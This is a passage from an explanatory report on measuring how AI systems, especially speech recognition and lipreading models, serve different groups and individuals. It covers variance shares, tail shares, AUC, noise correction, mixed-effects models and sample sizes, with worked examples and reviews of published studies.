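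Another useful number is the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. The difference between a random member of A and a random member of B averages 6 points. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{144+144}\approx 17$, because both people vary. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean, the chance that the member of A scores higher is

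$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6}{17}\right)\approx 64\%.$$

In the other 36% of pairs, the member of the worse-served group gets the better service.

For two equal-sized groups with normally distributed scores and the same standard deviation, all these figures depend only on $d$, the gap between the averages divided by that standard deviation. The between-group share is $d^2/(d^2+4)$, the overlap is $2\Phi(-d/2)$, and the probability of superiority is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. In the example, $d$ is 0.5.

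### The worst-served users

The gap looks more serious than it has so far if a score below 80 means the system is close to useless. The tail share is the percentage of a group's members who score below such a minimum. The minimum is 20 points, or 1.67 standard deviations, below group A's average, which gives a tail share of 4.8%. It is only 1.17 standard deviations below group B's average, which gives a tail share of 12.2%.

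If each group has a million users, 48,000 people in group A and 122,000 in group B are badly served. A member of group B is about two and a half times as likely to be badly served. With a minimum of 70, 0.6% of group A and 2.3% of group B fall below it, and the ratio is nearly four. A bell curve thins out increasingly fast away from its centre, so a modest shift in the average can multiply the number of people at the extreme.

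The table repeats the arithmetic for other gaps. Group A always averages 100, with a tail share of 4.8%.

| Gap between averages | Between-group share | Overlap | Member of A scores higher | Tail share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points | 1% | 92% | 56% | 7% |
| 6 points | 6% | 80% | 64% | 12% |
| 12 points | 20% | 62% | 76% | 25% |
| 24 points | 50% | 32% | 92% | 63% |

When the gap is 12 points, a quarter of group B is below the minimum, five times the rate in group A, even though 80% of the variance is within groups. Dismissing a disparity because only 20% of the variance is between groups would be a serious mistake.

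The between-group share also depends on how large the groups are. If group B made up 5% of users instead of half, the same six-point gap would give a share of about 1%. A small minority can be much worse off on average and barely affect the figure. Reducing the scores to pass or fail also lowers the share. With equal-sized groups and a pass mark of 80, it is under 2%, even though one group fails two and a half times as often as the other.

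### Equal averages and skewed groups

Equal averages don't guarantee equal service either. Suppose both groups average 100, but the standard deviation is 8 in group A and 16 in group B. The between-group share is zero, and a random member of either group has an even chance of scoring higher than a random member of the other. But the tail share, the fraction of members below 80, is about 0.6% in group A and 11% in group B. Group B has as many members above 120 as below 80, and they cancel out in the average, so a report that gave only subgroup averages would show no disparity.

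Reporting the standard deviation as well would reveal that problem, but it can miss others. Suppose the group averages are again 100 and 94, but 80% of group B score exactly 100 and the other 20% score 70, perhaps because they share a pronunciation that the system can't handle. Group B's standard deviation is still 12, so the between-group share is still 6%. But four out of five members now score above their group's average, and even they are 6 points away from it. The tail share is 20% instead of 12%, and the company would do best to work on that one pronunciation.

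When scores are skewed, a typical member of the group with the lower average can outscore a typical member of the other group. Suppose 80% of group A score 95 and the other 20% score 120, so group A still averages 100. If group B has a lower average, but 80% of its members score between 95 and 120 and the rest score below 95, a random member of group B outscores a random member of group A in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8).

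### Discriminatory accuracy

In epidemiology, discriminatory accuracy is how well a characteristic separates people who have an outcome from people who don't. Epidemiologists developed the concept mainly to judge diagnostic tests and risk factors. Merlo (2014), in *Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity*, argues that researchers should judge neighbourhoods, schools and other groupings the same way. Merlo criticizes the "tyranny of the means", the habit of treating a group's average risk as the risk of each member.

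A statistically significant difference between group averages can still be a very poor guide to how individual members compare. Significance means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap so large, and with enough people even a tiny gap will be significant. With 10,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 12, a gap of half a point would be significant, at about three standard errors from zero. Yet a random member of the better-served group would score higher than a random member of the other only 51% of the time. Testing more users makes the averages more precise without reducing the spread among users.

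Associations that look strong can also classify individuals badly. Epidemiologists often measure association with the odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. *Limitations of the odds ratio in gauging the performance of a diagnostic* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2004) considers a marker with an odds ratio of 3, which many researchers would call strong. If the marker wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it correctly flags only 25% of people who are ill. In the invented example, the odds ratio for scoring below 80 is about 2.8. If the company gave extra help to everyone in group B and nobody in group A, it would reach 72% of the users below 80, but 88% of the people it helped would not have needed it.

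A common measure of discriminatory accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a random person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Using only group membership to predict who will score below 80 gives an AUC of about 0.62.

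Knowing someone's social group often does little to improve predictions about them, even when group averages differ. Mulinari, Wemrell and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical and anti-categorical approaches to US racial/ethnic groupings*, analysed a telephone survey of 56,434 American adults about flu vaccination. In the raw data, 51% of white respondents had not had the seasonal vaccine, compared with 64% of Black and 67% of Hispanic respondents. Predicting who was unvaccinated from age alone gave an AUC of 0.658, and adding race and ethnicity raised it only to 0.663. Once the model included education and household poverty, adding race and ethnicity raised the AUC by just 0.001.

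They used these results to question proposals for vaccination campaigns aimed at particular racial groups, such as text messages to Black and Hispanic adults. The raw counts support this, since such a campaign would have reached only about 18% of the unvaccinated people in the survey. The small rise in AUC is weaker evidence that the racial gap is unimportant, because Black and Hispanic adults made up less than 15% of the sample, and a characteristic that sets apart only a small part of the population cannot raise the AUC much.

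Some groupings sort people better. *Social inequalities and the risk of multimorbidity in Mexican adults* reports an AUC of 0.76 and a between-group share of about 25% for multimorbidity, which means having several long-term illnesses at once. (For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually calculate the share on an underlying scale that the model assumes.) The study's groups combined several characteristics, including age. Multimorbidity affected 13% of people aged 20 to 59 and 47% of those aged 60 to 79, so it is not surprising that these groups sorted people better.

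### Poor prediction and large harms

Two analyses of birthweight show why researchers disagree about how much a low between-group share of variance matters. Mulinari, Juárez and colleagues (2015), in *Does Maternal Country of Birth Matter for Understanding Offspring's Birthweight?*, used records of 811,329 babies born in Sweden to mothers from 109 countries. Average birthweight by the mother's country of birth varied by 387 grams, from 3,290 to 3,677. About 3% of the variance was between countries, about 47% was between mothers from the same country, and 50% was between babies of the same mother. The same method put 24% of the variance in mothers' height between countries, so the low figure for birthweight was not a flaw of the method. They concluded that directing an intervention only at mothers from the countries with the lowest averages would be wrong. Such an intervention would include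 many mothers whose babies were a healthy weight and miss many whose babies were not.

In a tutorial, Evans and colleagues describe an analysis of births in New York City with numbers almost identical to those in the Swedish study. Social groups accounted for 2.9% of the variance in birthweight among babies from single births, and the highest and lowest group averages were 388 grams apart. They call this difference clinically meaningful and say it would be misleading to conclude from the 2.9% that inequity was low. Merlo helped write both the Swedish study and the tutorial.

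The conclusions are compatible. A mother's country of birth is a poor predictor of which babies will be light, but a difference of nearly 400 grams between groups is large. The between-group share also summarizes all the groups, most of which are close to the middle. If the Swedish data contained only the two countries at the extremes, in equal numbers, the formulas from the invented example would give a between-group share of about 14%, and a random baby from the higher group would be heavier than one from the lower group about 72% of the time.

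Many epidemiologists answer the argument from low discriminatory accuracy with Rose's distinction between the causes of individual cases and the causes of a population's average. Something that slightly harms everyone in a group does little to predict who will suffer, but it can still cause many cases. In the invented example, the gap between the groups accounts for 6% of the variance, yet an update that removed it by raising every group B score by six points would reduce the number of badly served members from 122,000 to 48,000.

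In the Swedish study, Mulinari and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say anti-smoking campaigns are justified, even though smoking status is a poor guide to who has lung cancer, because the benefit is large and the side effects are expected to be mild. They doubt this holds for interventions that target people by ethnicity or country of birth, which would treat some people needlessly and leave out others who need help.

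*Geographical and sociodemographic differences in statin dispensation after acute myocardial infarction*, a Swedish study of heart patients' prescriptions, warns that comparing averages can stigmatise members of groups with bad averages and give members of other groups false expectations. It recommends avoiding the usual emphasis on group averages when discriminatory accuracy is low. Stigma is a real danger, but this advice would be hard to defend for an AI system. A company that followed it in the invented example would play down a gap that leaves 74,000 more people badly served in one group than in the other.

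Dundas, Leyland and Macintyre (2014), whose research prompted Merlo's commentary, take a better position in *Dundas et al. Respond to "Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity"*. They argue that measures of variance and measures of association both matter. In a study of migration and self-rated health, Mulinari, Bredström and Merlo likewise ask researchers to report both together whenever considering an intervention.

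For an AI developer, the importance of discriminatory accuracy depends largely on the remedy. Training a speech system on more recordings of a dialect need not harm speakers whose speech it already recognizes correctly. But sending every speaker of that dialect to a human operator would inconvenience many people who had no problem, so the developer would first need to know how well dialect predicts failure.

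### When each person has only one outcome

Another defence of averages is that much of what happens to individuals is chance. Merlo attributes this view to the epidemiologists Davey Smith and Rockhill. Rockhill compares the problem to tossing a coin, where statistics can show whether heads came up more often than expected, but not why it came up on a particular toss. Merlo replies that what looks like chance may just be our ignorance of complicated mechanisms, and that researchers can study the differences between individuals.

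A yes-or-no outcome recorded once per person cannot show whether a group's average describes each of its members. Suppose every member of group B has a 12.2% chance of a failed request, every member of group A has a 4.8% chance, and each person makes one request. Group membership then predicts failure with an AUC of 0.62, the same as when some users had persistently poor service, but here each group's average is also every member's individual chance of failure. A low AUC in a survey that records one vaccination decision per person therefore does not prove that people in the same group had different underlying chances of being vaccinated.

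The same caution applies to an early use of this arithmetic in AI, *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018). They assigned each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. In their experiments, they measured unfairness as the variance of these benefits divided by twice the square of their mean. This is a rescaled variance, so it splits into parts between and within groups in the same way. They tested classifiers that predicted reoffending, using records of 5,786 criminal defendants. For one classifier, overall unfairness reached nearly 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender peaked at 0.01.

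Speicher and colleagues also trained classifiers under increasingly strict limits on the racial gap in false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders predicted to be high-risk. As unfairness between groups fell, unfairness within the white group rose almost steadily. At some settings overall unfairness also rose, so a developer who looked only at the gap between groups could have increased the total without noticing.

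However, each defendant had only one decision and one outcome. Two defendants with the same record can get the same prediction, and if only one of them reoffends, their benefits will differ. Some of the large within-group part must come from such cases, and an evaluator cannot tell from the data how much reflects people whom the classifier would repeatedly get wrong. Measuring that requires several results from the same person.

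## Telling real differences between people from noise

If each user gives a voice assistant one command and it carries out 80% of them, it may work 80% of the time for every user, or always for 80% of users and never for the rest. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, describes the same problem in medicine. When a treatment tried once on each patient succeeds in 70% of them, researchers often conclude that it doesn't work for the other 30%, although it may work 70% of the time for every patient.

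### Testing the same person again

A second command from each person separates the two possibilities. If the assistant fails everyone 20% of the time, it will fail twice for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of people. If it always fails the same 20% of people, it will fail twice for 20%. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If $q$ is a person's own failure rate, that person's chance of two failures is $q^2$, and averaging over everyone gives

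$$\text{share with two failures}=\bar q^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average failure rate. With an average of 20%, a share of 8% would mean that $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Two items per person are enough to estimate the size of the spread but not its shape. Suppose the assistant never fails half of one group and fails the other half 40% of the time. In another group, it fails 80% of members 10% of the time and the remaining 20% of members 60% of the time. Both groups have an average failure rate of 20%, and 8% of each group get two failures, so a two-item test can't distinguish them. But if a failure rate above 50% is unacceptable, the tail share is zero in the first group and 20% in the second. A third item would help, because 3.2% of the first group and 4.4% of the second would get three failures. *Learning Populations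 of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that $t$ pass-or-fail items per person carry information only about the averages of $q, q^2, \dots, q^t$, where $q$ is a person's failure rate.

This arithmetic assumes that a person's results are independent apart from their shared failure rate. Two commands given a minute apart in a noisy kitchen break that assumption, because the noise can spoil both and make a temporary problem look like a lasting one. Recordings from different days are safer. Running the system twice on one recording can't replace them, because it shows only how consistently the system handles that recording.

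The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmark questions instead of people. In an example from its *New Report* (2026), a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging logical arguments. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logical arguments, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

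### Subtracting the noise

With 20 items each, everyone has a usable person-level score, but luck still affects it. Across people,

$$\text{observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{sampling variance}.$$

The sampling variance is how much one person's score would vary if that person took the test many times. For a person with success rate $p$ on $t$ pass-or-fail items, it is $p(1-p)/t$.

Suppose the average score is 0.80 and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.12. The observed variance is 0.12² = 0.0144, and the sampling variance is about 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008. That leaves a true variance of 0.0064, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. (Allowing for the differences in $p$ between people gives 0.082.) More than half of the observed variance is noise. Even if everyone had the same true score, the observed standard deviation would be about 0.09.

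Raw spreads from different tests therefore can't be compared directly. If the same people had answered 100 items each, the observed standard deviation would have been about 0.09 instead of 0.12. A group whose members supplied fewer recordings will look more varied for that reason alone.

Noise also distorts the between-group share of the variance. Suppose two groups of equal size average 0.84 and 0.76, so the between-group variance is 0.04² = 0.0016. With the observed within-group variance of 0.0144, the between-group share is 10%. With the true within-group variance, it is about 19%. An evaluator who doesn't correct for noise overestimates how much members of a group differ and therefore underestimates the between-group share.

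The formula $p(1-p)/t$ doesn't suit word error rates, because errors in a transcript tend to come in clusters. One alternative is to split each person's recordings at random into two halves and score each half. If the recordings are independent, the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, and the covariance between the two scores across people directly estimates the variance in their true error rates.

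Finding the tail share takes more than the true standard deviation. Suppose the system works 80% of the time for everyone and the minimum is 70%, so the true tail share is zero. On a 20-item test, about 9% of people will still score below 70% by chance, and testing more people won't change that. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, study a better method, which looks for the distribution of true success rates that makes the observed scores most probable. The psychologist F. M. Lord studied the same problem with test scores in the 1960s.

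They measure error as the average distance by which the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. For a plain histogram of scores, this error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of items per person, however many people take the test. For their method, it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ when there are few items and very many people. With 20 items per person, any method has an expected error above 1.25 percentage points for some distribution. Since several distributions can fit the same scores equally well, an evaluator with few items per person should give a range for the tail share.

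### Pulling scores toward the average

An evaluator may also want a good estimate for each person. The most extreme scores are usually extreme partly by luck, so a better estimate lies closer to the group average $m$:

$$\text{estimate}=m+k\,(\text{score}-m),\qquad k=\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{observed variance}}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the 20-item example, $k$ is about 0.47. Someone with 11 correct results out of 20 has a raw score of 55% and an estimate of about 68%, while someone with a perfect score has an estimate of about 89%. Charles Stein discovered that shrinking a list of noisy estimates can reduce their total squared error. Efron and Morris (1975) used the method in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* to predict baseball players' batting averages and to estimate how common an infection was.

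Shrinkage infers a person's score partly from the group average. Unlike the ecological fallacy, it gives that average more weight when the group's members are more alike and when the test provides less information about the person. The estimate is the group average if the person has answered no items, but their own results get about 90% of the weight after 200.

The method can still treat people unequally. If one person from the group that averages 0.84 and one from the group that averages 0.76 each got 15 out of 20 items right, their estimates would be about 0.80 and 0.76. These may be the best forecasts for each person, but they would be a poor basis for deciding who deserves a refund.

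The shrunken estimates are also unsuitable for measuring spread, because they vary too little. In the example, their standard deviation is only about 0.056, compared with 0.082 for the true scores and 0.12 for the raw ones. A tail share calculated from them will usually be too low, because shrinkage moves the estimates for many badly served people above the minimum.

### False gaps between groups

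Ignoring the differences between people also makes comparisons between groups less reliable. Evaluators usually compare two groups of speakers by pooling each group's recordings, computing a word error rate for each group and taking the ratio. They often estimate the ratio's uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the recordings and checking how much the ratio varies. Sampling individual recordings this way treats 50 recordings by one person as recordings by 50 people.

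Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects model instead (ASR is automatic speech recognition). For recording $j$ by speaker $i$ in group $g$, their model amounts to

$$C_{ij}\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}),\qquad \lambda_{ij}=N_{ij}\;e^{\mu_g}\;e^{r_i}\;e^{\beta\cdot x_{ij}},\qquad r_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

$C_{ij}$ is the number of word errors and $\lambda_{ij}$ is its expected value. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a given rate. $N_{ij}$ is the number of words spoken, so a recording with twice as many words should have twice as many errors. $\mu_g$ is the effect of the speaker's group, and $x_{ij}$ contains other influences, such as age or the content of the sentence, with weights $\beta$. The speaker effect $r_i$ raises or lowers one person's error rate relative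 to what is typical for the group, and $\sigma$ measures how much speakers differ. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the typical error rate is 5%, about 95% of speakers have rates between 2.3% and 11%.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on simulated data in which the two groups had 5,000 ten-word recordings each and no true gap. Over 1,000 simulations, they counted how often each method wrongly detected a significant gap. A valid test at the usual 5% level should do so about 5% of the time.

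| Speakers per group | Speaker standard deviation ($\sigma$) | False gaps, usual method | False gaps, mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, each speaker made 50 recordings. A rough calculation suggests that the 5,000 recordings contained only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so the true uncertainty was more than twice the usual method's estimate.

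They then applied both methods to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with two test sets, Test-Clean (40 speakers) and Test-Other (33 speakers). In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer kind of system, the audio language model Qwen2-Audio. The table gives men's word error rate divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals. A gap is significant if the interval excludes 1.

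| Study and test set | Usual method | With speaker effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Test-Clean | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Liu and colleagues, Test-Other | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |
| Liu, Test-Clean | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.94) | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) |
| Liu, Test-Other | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) |

With the usual method, both systems are significantly better for men on one test set and significantly better for women on the other. None of the four gaps is significant once the model includes speaker effects. Adding these effects mainly changes the intervals and hardly changes the ratios.

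In the 2026 study, Liu also controlled for the content of the sentences and concluded that the gaps came largely from individual speakers and their sentences rather than gender. That conclusion is too strong, at least for Test-Clean, where the estimated error rate for men was still about 20% below that for women, with an interval from roughly 37% below to 7% above. Test-Clean has too few speakers to establish a gender gap or to rule out a large one.

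Some gaps remain after the correction. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, applied the 2021 model to Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands from 593 people in the United States. Black speakers had a significantly higher error rate than every other ethnic group. The estimated rate for white speakers was 0.51 times the rate for Black speakers (interval 0.45 to 0.57).

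For the same speech system, Veliche and colleagues found a slightly higher pooled word error rate for Hispanic speakers (5.09%) than for Black speakers (4.90%), but in their model, the Hispanic rate was only 0.54 times the Black rate. They don't explain this discrepancy. One possible explanation is that a few Hispanic speakers got very inaccurate transcripts. These would raise the pooled rate a lot but have less effect on $\mu$, which describes a typical speaker.

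The model has a single $\sigma$ for all groups, so it can't show that one group is more varied than another. Its bell curve for $r_i$ also fits badly if a small cluster of speakers does far worse than everyone else. Errors that come in bursts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and some of that extra noise may show up as differences between speakers. To report spread, an evaluator can fit a separate $\sigma$ for each group and add a random effect for each recording.

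A simpler fix for group comparisons is to resample whole speakers in the bootstrap, keeping all of a person's recordings together, as Lin and colleagues recommend. This matters less when each person contributes few recordings. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) used 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers, and resampling speakers instead of recordings changed the width of its intervals by only 3% to 4%. But a test set with one or two recordings per person is a poor basis for measuring the spread within groups.

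All of these methods require data that identify the speaker of each recording. Liu could not include speaker effects for a second benchmark because it had no speaker identifiers. Ginjala and colleagues report that Fair-Speech has none either, which is hard to reconcile with other researchers' use of speaker averages from it.

### How many people to test

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the error rates within each speaker's recordings first, then averaging across speakers. Otherwise, speakers with many recordings can dominate the result. Suppose nine speakers make 10 recordings each, with a word error rate of 10%, and a tenth speaker makes 910 recordings of the same length, with a rate of 40%. The pooled rate is about 37%, but the average across speakers is 13%.

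They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

$$n>\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of speakers' error rates. The normal distribution values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the significance level and the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size. For a gap of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and 80% power, Herron and colleagues calculate that each group needs about 35 speakers.

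That figure is right for a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15²/0.1² ≈ 35. But they describe the test as one-sided, which makes $z_\alpha$ 1.645 and the answer about 28. They also call $\sigma$ the variance, although the formula treats it as a standard deviation. If 0.15 were the variance, the answer would be about 235 speakers.

Ten points is a big gap, and smaller gaps require many more speakers. Because $\delta$ is squared, a gap of 5 points needs about 141 speakers per group and a gap of 2 points about 880. More recordings from the same speakers help only up to a point, as Herron and colleagues note, because they reduce the noise in each person's score but not the true differences between people.

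Measuring spread calls for a different balance. In the earlier example, with an average score of 0.80 and a true standard deviation of 0.08, an evaluator who can afford 1,000 items per group could divide them in several ways:

| People × items each | Standard error of the group average | Standard error of the true variance, relative to that variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.3 points | cannot estimate the variance |
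| 500 × 2 | 1.3 points | about 110% |
| 100 × 10 | 1.5 points | about 50% |
| 50 × 20 | 1.7 points | about 40% |

When the total number of responses is fixed, collecting two items per person barely reduces the precision of the average, but it gives a nearly useless estimate of the spread. Ten or twenty items per person give a much better estimate of the spread and make the average modestly less precise. Even then, the estimate of the spread is rough, and halving its error would take four times as many people.

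### Removing outlier speakers

Herron and colleagues suggest that when a group has few speakers, it can make sense to exclude a speaker whose results are far worse than the others'. In their tests on Fair-Speech, they removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the average. Some speakers had average word error rates above 100%, which the researchers thought probably reflected anomalies in individual speakers rather than the system's general performance.

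Removing these speakers is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical speaker and the group is small, but a report on spread is partly meant to show that such people exist. Suppose 48 of a group's 50 speakers have a word error rate of 10% and the other two have a rate of 90%. The two are nearly five standard deviations above the average, so the rule removes them. This lowers the group's average from 13.2% to 10% and the share of speakers with rates above 50% from 4% to zero.

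An error rate above 100% can result from a broken microphone or a wrong reference transcript, but it can also reflect a real problem for the user. It always means the system inserted words, because deletions and substitutions alone can't exceed the number of words spoken. Evaluators should listen to the recordings and exclude people only if there is a fault in the data. If they want a figure for the typical speaker, they can use the median without removing anyone.

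### Comparing many groups

Noise also exaggerates gaps when an evaluation covers many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined common summaries of disparity, such as the difference between the best and worst group, and found that all of them tend to be too high. For the variance of group scores, they give the size of the error:

$$E[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

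where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score. This is the correction for person-level scores again, with groups in place of people. Lum and colleagues trace the estimator to the statistician Cochran in 1954. When the subtraction gives a negative number, they set the result to zero.

In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the best and worst groups will typically be nearly 30 points apart by chance. Evaluators who divide people by race, gender and age at once can easily create this many small groups.

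An ordinary bootstrap makes the problem worse by resampling noisy data, which adds a second layer of noise. In that simulation, the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true variance of zero all 1,000 times, even after one correction. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

They also tested a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated differences between groups, but the doubly corrected ones included zero. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test data, so this is weak evidence that the model served everyone equally. The correction also requires accurate standard errors. If each person supplies many recordings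 and the evaluator treats the recordings as independent, $\sigma_k$ will be too small and the correction will remove too little noise.

Retraining a system can change the gaps too. Ginjala and colleagues trained a speech model six times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. On Fair-Speech, the word error rate for Black speakers varied by up to 4.68 points across the six versions, while the usual confidence interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide. Users of a released system get one version, so a careful test of that version still applies to them, but the results may not hold after the next update.

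## How much people in the same group differ: speech, lipreading and other systems

Differences between members of a group are easiest to measure in speech technology, because one person can supply many recordings and the system's output for each can be checked against a correct transcript. Even so, most speech researchers publish only group averages.

### Racial gaps in commercial speech recognition

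Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from Black speakers with 2,141 from white speakers by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

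The gap was much wider among the worst transcripts. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of white speakers', a ratio of about 14. These are percentages of snippets, not people, so they don't show how many Black speakers regularly got useless transcripts.

The results by place suggest that some differences between speakers were lasting. A linguist also went through 50 snippets from each place where the Black speakers lived and counted features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar.

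| Place | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 8.8 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 4.7 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | not counted |

The typical snippet from Rochester was transcribed almost as accurately as the typical one from Sacramento, so the 35% average error rate described the Black speakers in Rochester poorly. Error rates rose with the density of dialect features. Black men used more of these features than Black women and had a higher error rate (41% against 30%).

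This pattern suggests that the cause was how people spoke. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said word for word the same, and the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers. They concluded that the systems had trouble mainly with pronunciation and rhythm. The racial gap is still real, since a system that fails on this dialect fails mostly Black people.

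The evidence on differences between places is limited. Rochester had only 13 speakers, and the Princeville interviews came from cassette tapes made in 2004. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the east, so regional accents may explain part of the gap.

### Newer speech systems

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the regional problem by using only long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, who all read from word lists. Average error rates over four commercial systems were 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for ChicanX speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The gap between African American and white speakers depended on the system. Apple's error rates were 24% and 14% respectively, while IBM's were 21% for both groups.

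The tests took place in 2022, so these results are older than they look. They include no scores for individual people, and each group had only four people, far fewer than the 141 or so needed for a five-point gap under Herron and colleagues' assumptions.

More recent systems still have large gaps between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and late 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Picking the worst accent somewhat exaggerates the gap but should distort the trend less. These are also group averages, so they can't show whether the systems improved for some speakers of an accent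 and not for others.

We can expect such differences partly because speakers of a dialect don't all use its features equally often. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers for dropped final consonants, as in "tes" for "test", and missing verbs, as in "she happy". A missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while a dropped consonant mainly harmed recognition of the word it was in. When both occurred together, their effects roughly added up.

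This complicates the 2020 finding that pronunciation was the main problem, because a missing verb is a matter of grammar. The effect of dropped consonants may also be larger than it appears, because they were identified by software that agreed with one human coder on 64% of cases and with another on only 41%. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but were not consistently less sensitive to either feature. All five models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the best current systems may behave differently.

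### A lipreading score for each of 106 people

A lipreading system transcribes speech from silent video. In *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one on studio recordings of Korean speakers and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They set aside three recordings from each of 106 of these people, with 85 to 203 utterances per person, and computed each person's character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts written characters.

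The overall character error rate was 14.65%, but individual rates ranged from 1.0% to 52.2%. A quarter of the speakers were below 2.9%, half were below 7.3%, and a quarter were above 17.3%. Most speakers therefore had a lower error rate than the published average, which was about twice the median. That average seems to be taken over all the speech rather than over people, and would be about 12.3% if every speaker counted equally.

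An ordinary fairness report would probably compare women with men. It would show error rates of 14.54% and 14.75%, and readers might conclude that the system serves everyone about equally well.

The corpus also labels some speakers as professionals (announcers, actors and trainees). The error rate was 6.17% for the 80 ordinary speakers and 31.26% for the 26 professionals. The two groups were recorded doing different tasks, so this gap doesn't establish that professionals' lips are harder to read. Ordinary speakers only read scripts, and most of their sentences also appeared in the training data, spoken by other people. Professionals read scripts in about half of their recordings and talked spontaneously about a news article in the rest.

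The corpus doesn't mark which recordings are spontaneous. Park and colleagues treated a recording as spontaneous if other speakers had said fewer than 20% of its sentences. They could then compare like with like:

| Character error rate | Ordinary speakers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sentence that is in the training data | 4.79% | 13.31% |
| Reading a new sentence | 11.82% | 22.32% |
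| Speaking spontaneously | no recordings | 35.03% |

New wording added 7 points for ordinary speakers and 9 for professionals. Spontaneous speech added nearly 13 more. Professionals still did 8.5 to 10.5 points worse than ordinary speakers when reading the same kind of sentence, which the researchers attribute to the professionals' delivery.

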